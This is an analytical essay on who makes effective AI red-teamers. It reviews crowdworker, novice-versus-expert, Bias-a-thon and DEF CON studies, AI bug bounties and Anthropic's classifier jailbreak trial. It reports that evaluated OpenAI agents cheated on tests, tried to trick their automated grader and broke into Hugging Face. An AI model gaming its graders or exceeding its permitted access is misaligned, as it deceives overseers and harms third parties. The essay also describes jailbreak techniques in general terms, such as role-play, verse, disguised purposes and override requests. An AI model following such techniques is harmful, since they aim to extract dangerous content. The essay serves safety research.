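Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give a theoretical reason for mixing teams. The paper models a problem as a landscape in which higher points are better solutions, and gives each solver a set of rules for moving around it. A solver working alone climbs until her rules find nothing higher, but in a team, another solver with different rules can continue from that point. In the model, a team chosen at random from a diverse pool of solvers outperformed a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals in a large pool tend to have similar rules and get stuck at the same points.

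Diversity in this model means differences in how people represent and attack a problem. *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, an account of the research by Page's university, the University of Michigan, explains that it need not mean differences in race, gender or age. By the same reasoning, it need not mean differences in profession. A novelist and an engineer who both learned to jailbreak chatbots from the same forum might have almost the same set of rules.

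The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presents their paper as an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. One difficulty is that the theorem assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, someone else in the pool can make progress, which is close to what a company recruiting writers would like to find out. The result also depends on the landscape. Hong and Page's simulation assigns heights at random, so a solver can't use the height of one point to predict the heights of its neighbours. On smoother landscapes, where expertise is more useful, teams of the best individuals can outperform diverse teams.

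*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concludes, rightly it seems, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models do not give reliable evidence of when. The models describe how a mixed red team could do better, but they do not establish whether writers and engineers differ in the way this would require.

### A worked example

A mixed team can have an advantage even when red-teamers work separately, as they often do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has two failure types, A and B. Each engineer has a 1% chance of finding A and a 20% chance of finding B, and these chances are reversed for each writer.

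An engineer misses A 99% of the time, so the chance that all ten engineers on a team miss it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, and the chance that at least one finds it is 9.6%. With five engineers and five writers, the chance that everyone misses A is 0.99⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about 31.2%, and the chance that at least one person finds it is 68.8%. The same calculation works for B.

| Team | Finds A | Finds B | Finds both |
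|---|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers | 9.6% | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Five engineers and five writers | 68.8% | 68.8% | 47.4% |

By the time a tenth engineer joins, the team has very probably found failure type B, so another engineer adds little. A writer adds a lot because type A is still there to find. The mixed team is more than five times as likely as the ten engineers to find both types, although no writer is better overall than an engineer. However, the mixed team is less likely to find B. If B could help someone build a weapon and A is an off-colour joke, the ten engineers may be the better team.

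The example assumes that the chances are known, that everyone in a group has the same ones, and that testers are independent, so one tester's failure to find B doesn't change the next tester's chance of finding it. Real testers share tricks. If all ten engineers tried exactly the same things, they would do no better than one, and would find B only 20% of the time. If the writers also all copied each other, the mixed team would find each type 20.8% of the time. Both teams do much worse in this case, but mixing engineers and writers matters even more.

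The mixed team's advantage depends mostly on the assumption that writers are as good at finding A as engineers are at finding B. Suppose instead that each writer has a 2% chance of finding A and a 5% chance of finding B. The mixed team's chance of finding A is then 14.0%, slightly better than the engineers' 9.6%, but its chance of finding B drops to 74.6%. On average it finds fewer types than the ten engineers do, so replacing engineers with writers who are only a little different and much less effective makes the team worse.

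The mixed team in the example gains only because its members search different areas, much as an investor gains by holding different shares. Scott Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that diversity helps in problem solving because people can instead combine their tools to do what none of them could do separately. If he is right, a mixed team could achieve more than the example suggests, at least in a company that lets its writers and engineers work together. Most of the hired testers described in job adverts seem to work alone.

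### Failures that no writer would look for

Some failures have nothing to do with story, character or slang. Attack software can repeatedly alter a string of characters, keeping the changes that make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. The resulting string may look like nonsense to a person and still work. Writers have no reason to look for a meaningless string and could hardly find one by hand. The encoded requests that Wei and colleagues used are a milder case, since a person can produce them, but the idea comes from computing.

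Failures that happen without any attacker pose a more serious challenge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills, though no user had coaxed them into it with a story. OpenAI invited METR, a research nonprofit, to investigate, and it published its findings in August. Around 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the tests, some of which were impossible to solve, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The agents tried to trick the automated system that marked their answers, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of their efforts to learn how to exploit that system.

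A gamer might well have predicted that players in an unwinnable game would look for a way to cheat. But someone would still have had to build an evaluation where this could happen, run it with hundreds of agents and work out what they had done. METR's three-person team relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to search the records, because reading them by hand would have taken far too long. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. A tester with only a chat window could not find this out, because it takes engineers with access to the training data.

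As companies release more agents, failures of this kind may make up a larger share of the ones that matter, leaving a smaller share that writers can find. Writers would still be useful, since anyone attempting prompt injection has to word the hidden instruction so that the agent will follow it. On balance, the incident is a strong reason not to treat testing by conversation as a substitute for engineering work.

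### Three predictions

If the assumptions are broadly right, they should affect what happens when people with different backgrounds test the same system.

Given the same model, task, time and instructions, non-engineers should succeed about as often as engineers. This prediction follows most directly from the idea that models respond to skills people learn by writing and talking. Recruiting non-engineers probably wouldn't make sense if they did far worse, but it still would if they did only modestly worse, because the slightly weaker writer in the worked example would still add something to a team of engineers.

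Writers and gamers should also find different types of failures than engineers do, which matters more for coverage but is harder to test. Researchers would have to sort the failures into types without knowing who had found them. Any two groups will find somewhat different failures by chance, so researchers would also need to compare two groups of engineers and check that writers differ from engineers by more than those two groups differ from each other.

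Finally, their advantage should last as models improve, though early figures from Wei and colleagues give some reason for doubt. The best role-play text worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, while encoded requests worked better on the two stronger models than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But three models from two companies, all from 2023, are too few to show a trend. The failure of an old text also shows only that it no longer works, and a good writer would have written a new one. A fair test would repeat the comparison on successive generations of models and let both groups invent new attacks each time.

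## Do testers without engineering training find as much, and do they find different things?

The first two predictions were that non-engineers succeed about as often as engineers and that they find different types of failures. None of the studies below tests writers and engineers under the same conditions. One compares people with more and less jailbreaking experience, and the others mostly show what an untrained or mixed group can do, without a comparison group.

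### How often untrained testers succeed

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on a set of chatbots. Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers asked them to get an AI assistant to say offensive or harmful things, gave a few example topics and otherwise let them decide what to try. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances to see a failure.

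The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 per attack. After each attack, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and reported succeeding about 35% of the time. This figure covers both easy and hard targets, because Anthropic randomly assigned workers to models of three sizes with different amounts of protection. The hardest system to attack produced 16 replies, used a second model to rank them by harmfulness, and showed the worker only the two least harmful.

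A tester's own opinion is also a fairly poor guide to whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was 0.32 for the five-point ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of around 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. Because the number of attacks doesn't measure skill, the researchers also estimated each person's effectiveness, using a model's score for the most harmful reply in each conversation. Some workers were particularly effective and others were not. Models were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the most active workers did well just because they got easier ones. If skill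 varies this much among lay testers, a company's results will depend heavily on whether it finds skilled ones.

Nobody knows what the best attackers had in common, including whether they worked as programmers. Only 115 workers answered a survey, which asked about education and age but not occupation. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers could not match them to the attacks. About two thirds of the respondents had a college degree, twice the national share.

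*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a comparison. The researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 people who gave themselves 5 or less counted as novices and the other 46 as experts. Everyone tried to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a convincing fake news story, with no limit on attempts. Half of each group could also ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts. The researchers graded GPT-3.5's replies by hand, from an outright refusal to a detailed answer.

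Experts were more likely than novices to get a detailed reply and to succeed several times, and some novices got only refusals. Many novices did succeed, and Yu and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that people often succeeded whatever their expertise, but a recruiter who read only the abstract might conclude that experience makes no difference. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. The paper reports no significance test for experience, so it is hard to say how firm the gap between novices and experts is. Its measure of repeated success also adds up the scores from all of a person's attempts, so a high score can reflect persistence as well as skill.

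The novices struggled partly because they didn't know where to begin. Of the 46 novices, 39 started by asking directly for the fake story, compared with 11 of the experts, and all of these requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. The researchers had shown nobody an example of a jailbreak, to avoid influencing what people tried. A company has no reason to withhold examples, and half an hour of instruction might remove much of the novices' disadvantage.

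GPT-3.5 was also an easy target. When the researchers used software to repeatedly reword 766 of the participants' failed attempts, 729 eventually worked. People of very different skill can all succeed against an easy target, so the novices' success is weak evidence of how they would do against the much better defended models of 2026.

### A claim that lay testers do just as well

Penn State's news release *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* makes a much stronger claim, that everyday users' intuitive strategies were "just as effective" as experts' technical ones. It concerns the Bias-a-thon, a contest the university held in autumn 2023, in which students and staff submitted prompts that had led an AI tool to produce something biased. The 52 contestants submitted 75 valid entries, and the four best prompts won between $250 and $1,000.

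The research behind the release does not show this. In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025) compared the kinds of strategies contestants used with those of experts in earlier publications. They did not have experts look for the same biases in the same models. To test whether the contestants' prompts would work again, they rewrote 66 of them in standard formats and ran each on nine models, counting 53 (80%) as reproducible.

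That 80% is not an attack success rate, because contestants submitted only the prompts that had worked for them and nobody counted the failures. The standard for reproducing a result was also lenient. If a prompt asked the model to write something, such as a story, one biased reply from any of the nine models was enough.

The researchers turned another 35 prompts into a choice between two options, such as whether a doctor or a nurse had been late. Each model chose 20 times, and a prompt passed if at least one model picked the same option more than 70% of the time (at least 15 times out of 20). If the models had chosen at random, each would have had about a 4.1% chance of picking one option that often. With nine models, each prompt would have had about a 32% chance (1 − 0.9586⁹) of passing by luck.

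Chance can't explain the whole result, because several of the models had strong and consistent preferences. But the measure also ignores the direction of the preference, so a model that reliably chose against the stereotype would have counted as reproducing the bias.

### What the DEF CON challenge adds

The 2023 challenge at DEF CON should have been a good opportunity to compare testers from different backgrounds. Its organisers counted 2,244 participants, who had more than 17,000 conversations with eight models on 21 topics, according to the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The organisers' announcement, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* (Business Wire), says the participants included 220 community-college students and others from organisations usually left out of the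 early stages of a new technology.

ITPro Today reports success rates of 76% for mathematics, 61% for geography and 45% for law. These rates do not separate the students from the professional hackers, and the organisers' summary calls all the participants "hackers".

Even if someone separated the students' results from the professionals', comparing their overall success rates would be misleading. If the students mostly attempted mathematics and the professionals mostly attempted law, the students would come out well ahead even if both groups were equally good at each topic. Some companies also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. A fair comparison would need to match the groups on both topic and model, but the published data do not label the replies by company.

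There is good evidence that people without special training can make chatbots fail, and some evidence that jailbreaking experience makes them better at it. It is still unclear whether writers do as well as engineers.

### Whether they find different failures

The Anthropic crowdworkers mostly tried to elicit obvious harms. The reviewers tagged their sample of conversations by topic, and the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying or cheating. Child abuse, terrorism and self-harm were less common. Reviewers also often used the tag "Other", so the workers found some harms that the researchers had not anticipated in their list of topics. Ganguli and colleagues noticed a small group of clever, subtle attempts to elicit misinformation among the nearly 39,000 attacks.

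Some workers submitted the same request for an insult repeatedly, changing only a word or two each time, which was a sensible way to earn more per hour.

Anthropic's own staff also tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character. The two groups did find different things, as the second prediction says they should. But role-play is about the first thing one would expect a writer to try, so the fact that the staff found it counts somewhat against the argument that companies need writers. The comparison is unfair, though, because the staff knew the models well and used role-play against models trained with human feedback, which received only 7,871 of the crowd's attacks.

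The fake-news experiment is better evidence in favor of outsiders. The experts tended to copy jailbreaks already in circulation, including their keywords and their names for imaginary AI models. The novices' prompts were more varied, and Yu and colleagues think this may be because the novices had seen fewer examples. Several novices claimed that their request would protect somebody, an approach the researchers had not found in their collection of 448 existing jailbreaks. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed reply.

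This fits the idea that people who don't know the standard methods will search elsewhere. It also means the instruction I suggested above for novices would have a drawback.

 Examples would get novices past their first refusals, but might also lead them to copy the same jailbreaks as everyone else.

The novelty was fairly modest, though. The novices had found a new version of disguising a request's purpose, which was already one of the researchers' five categories of jailbreak. Everyone was trying to produce the same fake news story, so the experiment could reveal new ways of causing a failure but not new kinds of harm. Participants suggested two more strategies in a survey afterwards, but both were less effective when the researchers tried them.

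### Knowing what to look for

Bias-a-thon contestants could choose what to look for, and some relied on what they already knew. One interviewee, who had degrees in music, history and religious studies, asked about subjects where a one-sided answer would be easy to spot. Another guessed that gay characters would be scarce in a model's training data and asked for ten love stories. None included a gay couple. Guo and colleagues contrast these strategies with experts' more technical methods, such as computer-generated strings of characters. Contestants and experts both used role-play and invented scenarios.

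"Non-expert" in this study means someone who doesn't specialise in language models. Six of the nine contestants interviewed came from computing or a closely related field, including a cybersecurity student who found that a model chose to hire an AI over a data science undergraduate. A company recruiting from outside technology would not count many of these contestants as non-engineers.

Amulya Yadav, who organised the contest, told Penn State that it had revealed "a completely fresh set of biases". His example was a winning entry showing that models judged people with clear skin more trustworthy than people with acne. But in their paper, he and his co-authors regretted that the reproducible biases still concerned areas such as jobs, hiring and crime, where researchers had been reporting bias for years. The contest seems to have turned up an unusual bias or two among many familiar ones.

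Language provides the clearest case of testers finding something others would miss. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held an Asia-Pacific red teaming challenge covering nine countries and ten languages. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that the organizers wanted to correct a mostly Western focus in existing work. Testers achieved more successful exploits in the regional languages than in English, where safety measures were stronger, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

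A larger number of successes could partly reflect more attempts, so comparing success rates would be more convincing. Still, no amount of engineering skill would have let a team working only in English find these failures. An engineer with the right background could have found them, though, as with the caste example at DEF CON.

Local knowledge can matter within one language too. At DEF CON, Carlos Moreno examined how students in his home state of Oklahoma might use chatbots to deal with conflicts over the teaching of history (CyberScoop, *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*). Someone from another state would have been less likely to think of his questions.

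Public events may not make full use of such ideas. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* criticises them for letting the public evaluate only systems that companies have already built. A parent from Oklahoma might want to ask whether a school should use a chatbot for history lessons at all, but a contest that awards points for bad replies provides no way to raise that question. The report regards public education as a second purpose of these events, which is a reason to hold them even if they find few new failures. DEF CON's organisers changed their approach in 2024, when the event simulated a realistic evaluation of a model instead of collecting one-off prompts, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

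Lay testers also have the advantage that their attacks resemble ordinary use. The most successful strategies at DEF CON were hard to tell apart from normal prompting, and according to OODA Loop's summary, innocent users can push a model towards a biased or false answer just by mentioning their preferences. A failure that a student triggers with an everyday question will probably affect more people than one that requires a string of computer-generated characters. A company that wants to know which failures will be most common may therefore learn more from typical users than from talented attackers.

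### Did anyone need a poet?

Researchers reported in 2025 that language models are less likely to refuse harmful requests written in verse. Whether this is a reason to hire poets depends on what they contribute. Once somebody has thought of using verse, anyone can write a few rhyming lines or ask a chatbot for them. If clumsy verse works as well as good verse, testers need only the idea of using it, which an engineer could have had.

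A company could test whether poets' skill matters by giving the same requests to poets, to people who never write poetry and to software, and comparing how often the resulting poems worked. If the poets' versions did best, their skill would be worth paying for. Otherwise, the company would need only one person with an unusual idea, and that person's occupation would be hard to predict.

### Background, practice or self-selection

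Suppose a company hires ten novelists as testers and they do very well. Their background may have helped, because novelists know how to make a scene convincing. They may have had more practice, from months of playing with chatbots before they applied. Or these ten may be unusually curious and persistent, and other novelists would do badly. The company should look for more novelists if background matters most, train whoever is available if practice does, and hold an open trial if the good testers are a self-selected few.

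The studies differ in what they can say about these explanations.

| Study | Compares professions? | Compares experience? | How testers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | No | No | Chose the task online and decided how much to do |
| Yu and colleagues | No | Yes, as rated by the testers | Social media and word of mouth |
| Guo and colleagues | No | No | Entered a university contest |
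| DEF CON summary in OODA Loop | No | No | Took part at a hacker conference |

Only the fake-news experiment separates the effect of practice from other factors, and it does so imperfectly. Participants rated their own knowledge, few rated it 8 or higher, and people who know a lot about jailbreaking may also be more interested in it. None of the four studies can isolate the effect of profession.

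Self-selection could matter a great deal in tests for bias. In a separate study, Penn State researchers showed people an emotion-recognition AI system and its obviously skewed training data. Penn State reports that the study involved 769 participants in three experiments. Users overwhelmingly failed to notice the racial bias, according to Rogers in *PSU study*. Bias-a-thon contestants volunteered to look for bias and could win money for finding it, so their success doesn't mean a random group of lay people would notice the same things.

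An organiser can recruit testers without settling which explanation is right, as a 2024 exercise shows. Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST invited any adult living in the United States to test three AI systems online, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* says this produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines.

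That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that background made no difference. To judge that, we would also need to know the backgrounds of the entrants who missed the top 30. If half of the entrants were engineers, for example, then a top 30 that was also half engineers would mean their training probably gave them no advantage, while a top 30 of nearly all engineers would mean it probably did.

Researchers could run a better experiment without much difficulty by recruiting writers and engineers who had never tried to jailbreak a model, paying them equally and having them attack the same model over several sessions. A gap between the groups in the first session would suggest that background matters, and if the gap closed in later sessions, practice could make up for it. To check for self-selection, they could offer enough money that nearly everyone invited agreed to take part, then see whether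 the keenest people did better than the rest. The fake-news experiment cost only $1,380 in gift cards for its 92 participants, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

Until someone runs such an experiment, recruiting through an open trial looks safer than favoring any profession. A trial identifies people who are good at the task, whatever the reason, and the large differences among the Anthropic crowdworkers suggest there is a lot to gain from finding them. The trial should also record which failures each person finds, because the highest scorers may all search in similar ways, as they did in Hong and Page's model.

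### Where lay testers fall short

Lay testers are badly placed to judge answers about weapons, drugs or disease. They may mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one, or overlook a detail in a brief, dull answer that would help someone cause harm. Some of the Anthropic crowdworkers asked for instructions on making explosives or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether those workers knew enough to evaluate the replies.

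Testers' ability to judge a reply affects the search for failures as well as the grading afterwards. Testers improve an attack by seeing whether the last attempt got them closer. Someone trying to obtain a fake news story can tell by reading the reply. Someone asking about a toxin without knowing any chemistry can't, and may give up on a promising approach or spend an hour refining nonsense. Even personal data was difficult to verify. The crowdworkers made 916 attacks aimed at extracting it, and some of the addresses they obtained appeared to be invented, while identity numbers were hard to check.

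Ganguli and colleagues suggest asking specialist organisations to test such areas, or letting crowdworkers flag attacks that need an expert to judge. Flagging would help with an obvious request about explosives, but less so when the tester doesn't realise that a reply is dangerous. Experts would therefore also need to check some unflagged conversations.

The researchers also saw no attacks that tried to make the Anthropic models write harmful programs, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. Lack of skill may not be the only reason, since the instructions never mentioned code. But a lay tester who did obtain a malicious program would struggle to tell whether it worked without being able to read it or run it safely.

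Agents that write and run code make this harder still. When a chatbot fails, the failure is usually in the reply, where the tester can see it. An agent can delete the wrong file or send data to the wrong server, then give a polite summary of its work that looks accurate. A lay tester could notice that an agent had emailed a stranger or bought the wrong plane ticket, but somebody has to read the agent's commands and the system's records to find out what it did on the computer. Engineers could build a tool that describes those actions in plain English, but the lay tester would see only the kinds of action the engineers had thought to include.

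## How does this differ from a security bug bounty?

Security teams designed bug bounties to pay outsiders for reporting flaws in software, as Google has done for its websites since November 2010. A company could in principle add its chatbot to its bounty to attract writers and gamers as testers, but almost every step is harder when the flaw is in how a model behaves.

### A bounty from start to finish

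Suppose a customer of an online shop changes a number in a web address and sees a stranger's invoice. She checks the published scope of the shop's bug bounty, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw that qualify. Google's scope, for example, covers in principle any of its web services that handles reasonably sensitive user data. The customer then sends a report with the steps she took. The shop's staff repeat the steps to confirm the flaw, rate its severity, and look for earlier reports, because usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. They pay her, and a programmer adds the missing check on who is asking for an invoice. After that, she can publish what she found.

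The procedure works because everyone agrees that customers shouldn't see each other's invoices and the trick works every time. Anyone else who finds the trick has found the same flaw, and the repair stops it for everyone. None of these conditions reliably holds for a chatbot.

### What the companies will pay for

OpenAI's original bounty, launched in April 2023, offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and nothing for jailbreaks. The company thought safety problems in models did not suit a bounty, according to *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

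Google began paying for some AI flaws in October 2023. Google (2023) excluded harms that people could already cause with other tools, such as getting a chatbot to give a harmful answer that was already online. It also excluded jailbreaks, and explained why a year later in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who performs it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be infinitely many.

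Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025 that offers up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks and other content problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages people to report these problems.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems on March 25, 2026. It covers problems such as attacks that hijack someone else's agent, but not jailbreaks. A reply that is merely rude or contains information anyone could find with a search engine earns nothing. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and the company could take a distinct step to fix them.

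The exceptions are for weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 16, offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of requests. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI runs a private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology and has doubled its top reward to $50,000.

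| Programme | Date of rules | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Is other harmful content in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | March 2026 | No | Case by case |
| OpenAI, private biology bounty | 2026 | Yes, if universal | No |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | March 2026 | Yes, if universal and about biological threats | No |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | 2026 | Yes, if about cyberattacks | No |
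| SecurityWeek on Google's AI bounty | October 2025 | No | No |

The DEF CON tester who noticed that a chatbot ignored caste discrimination would probably earn nothing from any of these programmes. The bounties pay for failures in biology and computer security, where most lay testers can't judge the answers.

The biology programmes partly avoid that problem by giving testers a fixed set of questions and grading the answers. A novelist who knew no biology could therefore compete, if the company admitted her. For its July 2025 round, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so the novelist would have to qualify through her experience of red teaming.

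### Reproducing a failure and rating it

A model's replies vary, so a bounty's staff may repeat a tester's steps exactly and see nothing wrong. Google found that even with a well-written report and a clear screen recording, its staff sometimes couldn't tell whether they were making a mistake, the report was wrong, or the failure happened about once in a hundred tries.

If a failure happens once in a hundred tries, staff who try 100 times have a 36.6% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). They would need 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many tries is practical for a single message that software can resend, but much less practical for a twenty-turn conversation in which the tester adapted to each reply. Differences between closely related models also make failures harder to reproduce, as do later adjustments to the same model, which can make a failure disappear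 and come back.

OpenAI deals with this by accepting attacks that hijack an agent only if they work at least 50% of the time. A fixed threshold is easy to understand, but the result still depends on how many times staff try the attack. An attack with a true success rate of 50% has a 37.7% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts. The threshold also excludes attacks that could do real damage. If a hidden instruction works on one agent in ten, a criminal who sends it to ten thousand agents can expect to hijack about a thousand.

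Severity is even harder to judge, because the same reply can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Advice on going without food for two days might help an adult preparing for a medical procedure but harm a teenager with an eating disorder. The shop in the earlier example could count the invoices it had exposed, but a chatbot company can't easily count the users a reply might harm.

Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and in 2026 it proposed one for cyberattacks. According to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, the criteria include how widely known the technique is, how easily someone could turn it into a tool for others, and whether it unlocks one request, one type of request or everything the user asks afterwards.

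These are sensible measures of what a jailbreak would be worth to an attacker, but they don't suit failures that happen without an attacker. For example, when a chatbot gives worse advice to speakers of one dialect, there is no technique that someone could turn into a tool.

### Duplicates, repairs and publication

Suppose one tester gets a forbidden answer by putting the request in a ghost story, and another gets it by putting the request in a football commentary. If both succeeded because safety training included too little fiction, they have found one type of failure. But the two may have different causes, and nobody can check by looking up a faulty line of code.

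The company still has to decide whether the two reports are duplicates. If it treats them as duplicates, the second tester gets nothing, even though her version might still work after the company has dealt with the first. If it treats them as separate, testers can earn money by rewriting one attack over and over, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did. The company could retrain the model on the ghost story and check whether the commentary still works, but retraining is an expensive way to process a report and could change other behaviour too.

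Fixing an AI system's failures is also less certain than fixing a security bug. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security loophole, which needs a fix, from a risk that comes with a useful feature. The company can often only limit the second kind. A model's ability to write convincing fiction is a useful feature that carries such a risk. Retraining the model may make failures harder to find without eliminating them, as happened at Redwood.

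One researcher reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. He says he later retried one of them and Claude still failed on exactly the same prompts. His account, relayed by iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an automated Greek news summary, is unconfirmed. It is quite plausible, since results vary between runs and between versions of a model, and it needn't mean that the company did nothing.

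Software companies usually ask people not to publish a flaw until the company has had time to fix it. Google applies the same policy to its AI products and sums it up as "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic's model safety programme is stricter. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission before publishing any jailbreak, even a resolved one.

Anthropic treats flaws in other people's software differently. In November 2026 it said it would give software makers 30 days, down from 90, to fix serious flaws found by its models before it made them public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. There is a decent case for treating jailbreaks more cautiously, since a published one might help someone get information about a biological weapon and might work on other companies' models. But those companies would also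 benefit from knowing about it, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the bounty improves safety.

Bounties can still work for AI flaws that resemble ordinary security flaws. In the first year of its AI rewards, Google received more than 140 reports, paid over $50,000 and made changes in response to about one report in six, a rate similar to that of its other bounties. Jailbreaks were excluded, so the figure doesn't show how well a bounty would work for them.

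### A bounty for jailbreaks

Anthropic tried to avoid many of these difficulties by choosing the harmful questions in advance and setting a numerical standard for success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested two filters that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One filter checked the user's messages and the other checked the model's replies. Anthropic had trained both on examples that a language model generated from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

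About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, nearly all of them through its public announcement. The language model Claude 3 Opus scored applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the highest scorers. Applicants also said whether they were new to jailbreaking, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited had some experience, and a fair number were full-time bounty hunters. The group included professors, contractors and "motivated newcomers", but Sharma and colleagues do not compare results by background.

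Only 183 of the 405 counted as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 messages and the filters blocked at least three. Over two months, these 183 spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, or about 26 hours each. The estimate comes from usage logs, adjusted to match the hours that 69 testers reported, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000" because of the low end of that interval.

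The testers had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it worked on all ten. To qualify for payment, each answer needed at least half the detail that a version of the model without safety training would typically give. A language model graded the answers by checking for key pieces of information. Testers learned which answers had passed and could then try once more. The top prize was $15,000, with smaller sums for getting fewer questions answered.

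Nobody won the top prize. The testers submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or off topic. Nine reports passed more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed more than five, and no tester passed more than six across all their reports. The number of reports that passed each question ranged from four for the hardest to more than thirty for the easiest.

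One report that seemed to succeed completely depended on an ordinary programming mistake, which let testers see a little more text after the filter had flagged a reply. A conventional bug bounty would have been the right place to report that mistake.

Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a dangerous question until it seemed innocent, and others drew out very long replies that were likely to contain the key terms. Neither method requires programming, and a writer might do both well. But many of the answers were too vague to help anyone build a weapon, so the testers had found a weakness in the test more than in the filters.

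The researchers also ran a tenth of the testers' prompts on versions of the model with different protections. The attack success rate was about 16% with no safety training, 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the filter on user messages added, and 0.5% with both filters. The first figure is low because many of the reworded questions no longer asked for what the grader was looking for, so the small difference between the first two figures doesn't show that safety training has almost no effect.

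The trial is good evidence that the filters made a universal jailbreak hard to find, but the filters would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which no company could accept in a product. Anthropic also designed the defence, chose the questions and set the standard, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the research, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system. This time they faced eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and could see immediately from an automatic grader whether they had passed.

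Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. The team used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another entrant came close to finding one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. They made up 1.2% of the 339 reported entrants, but the true share may be lower. Anthropic also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, so its count of entrants may leave out those who didn't.

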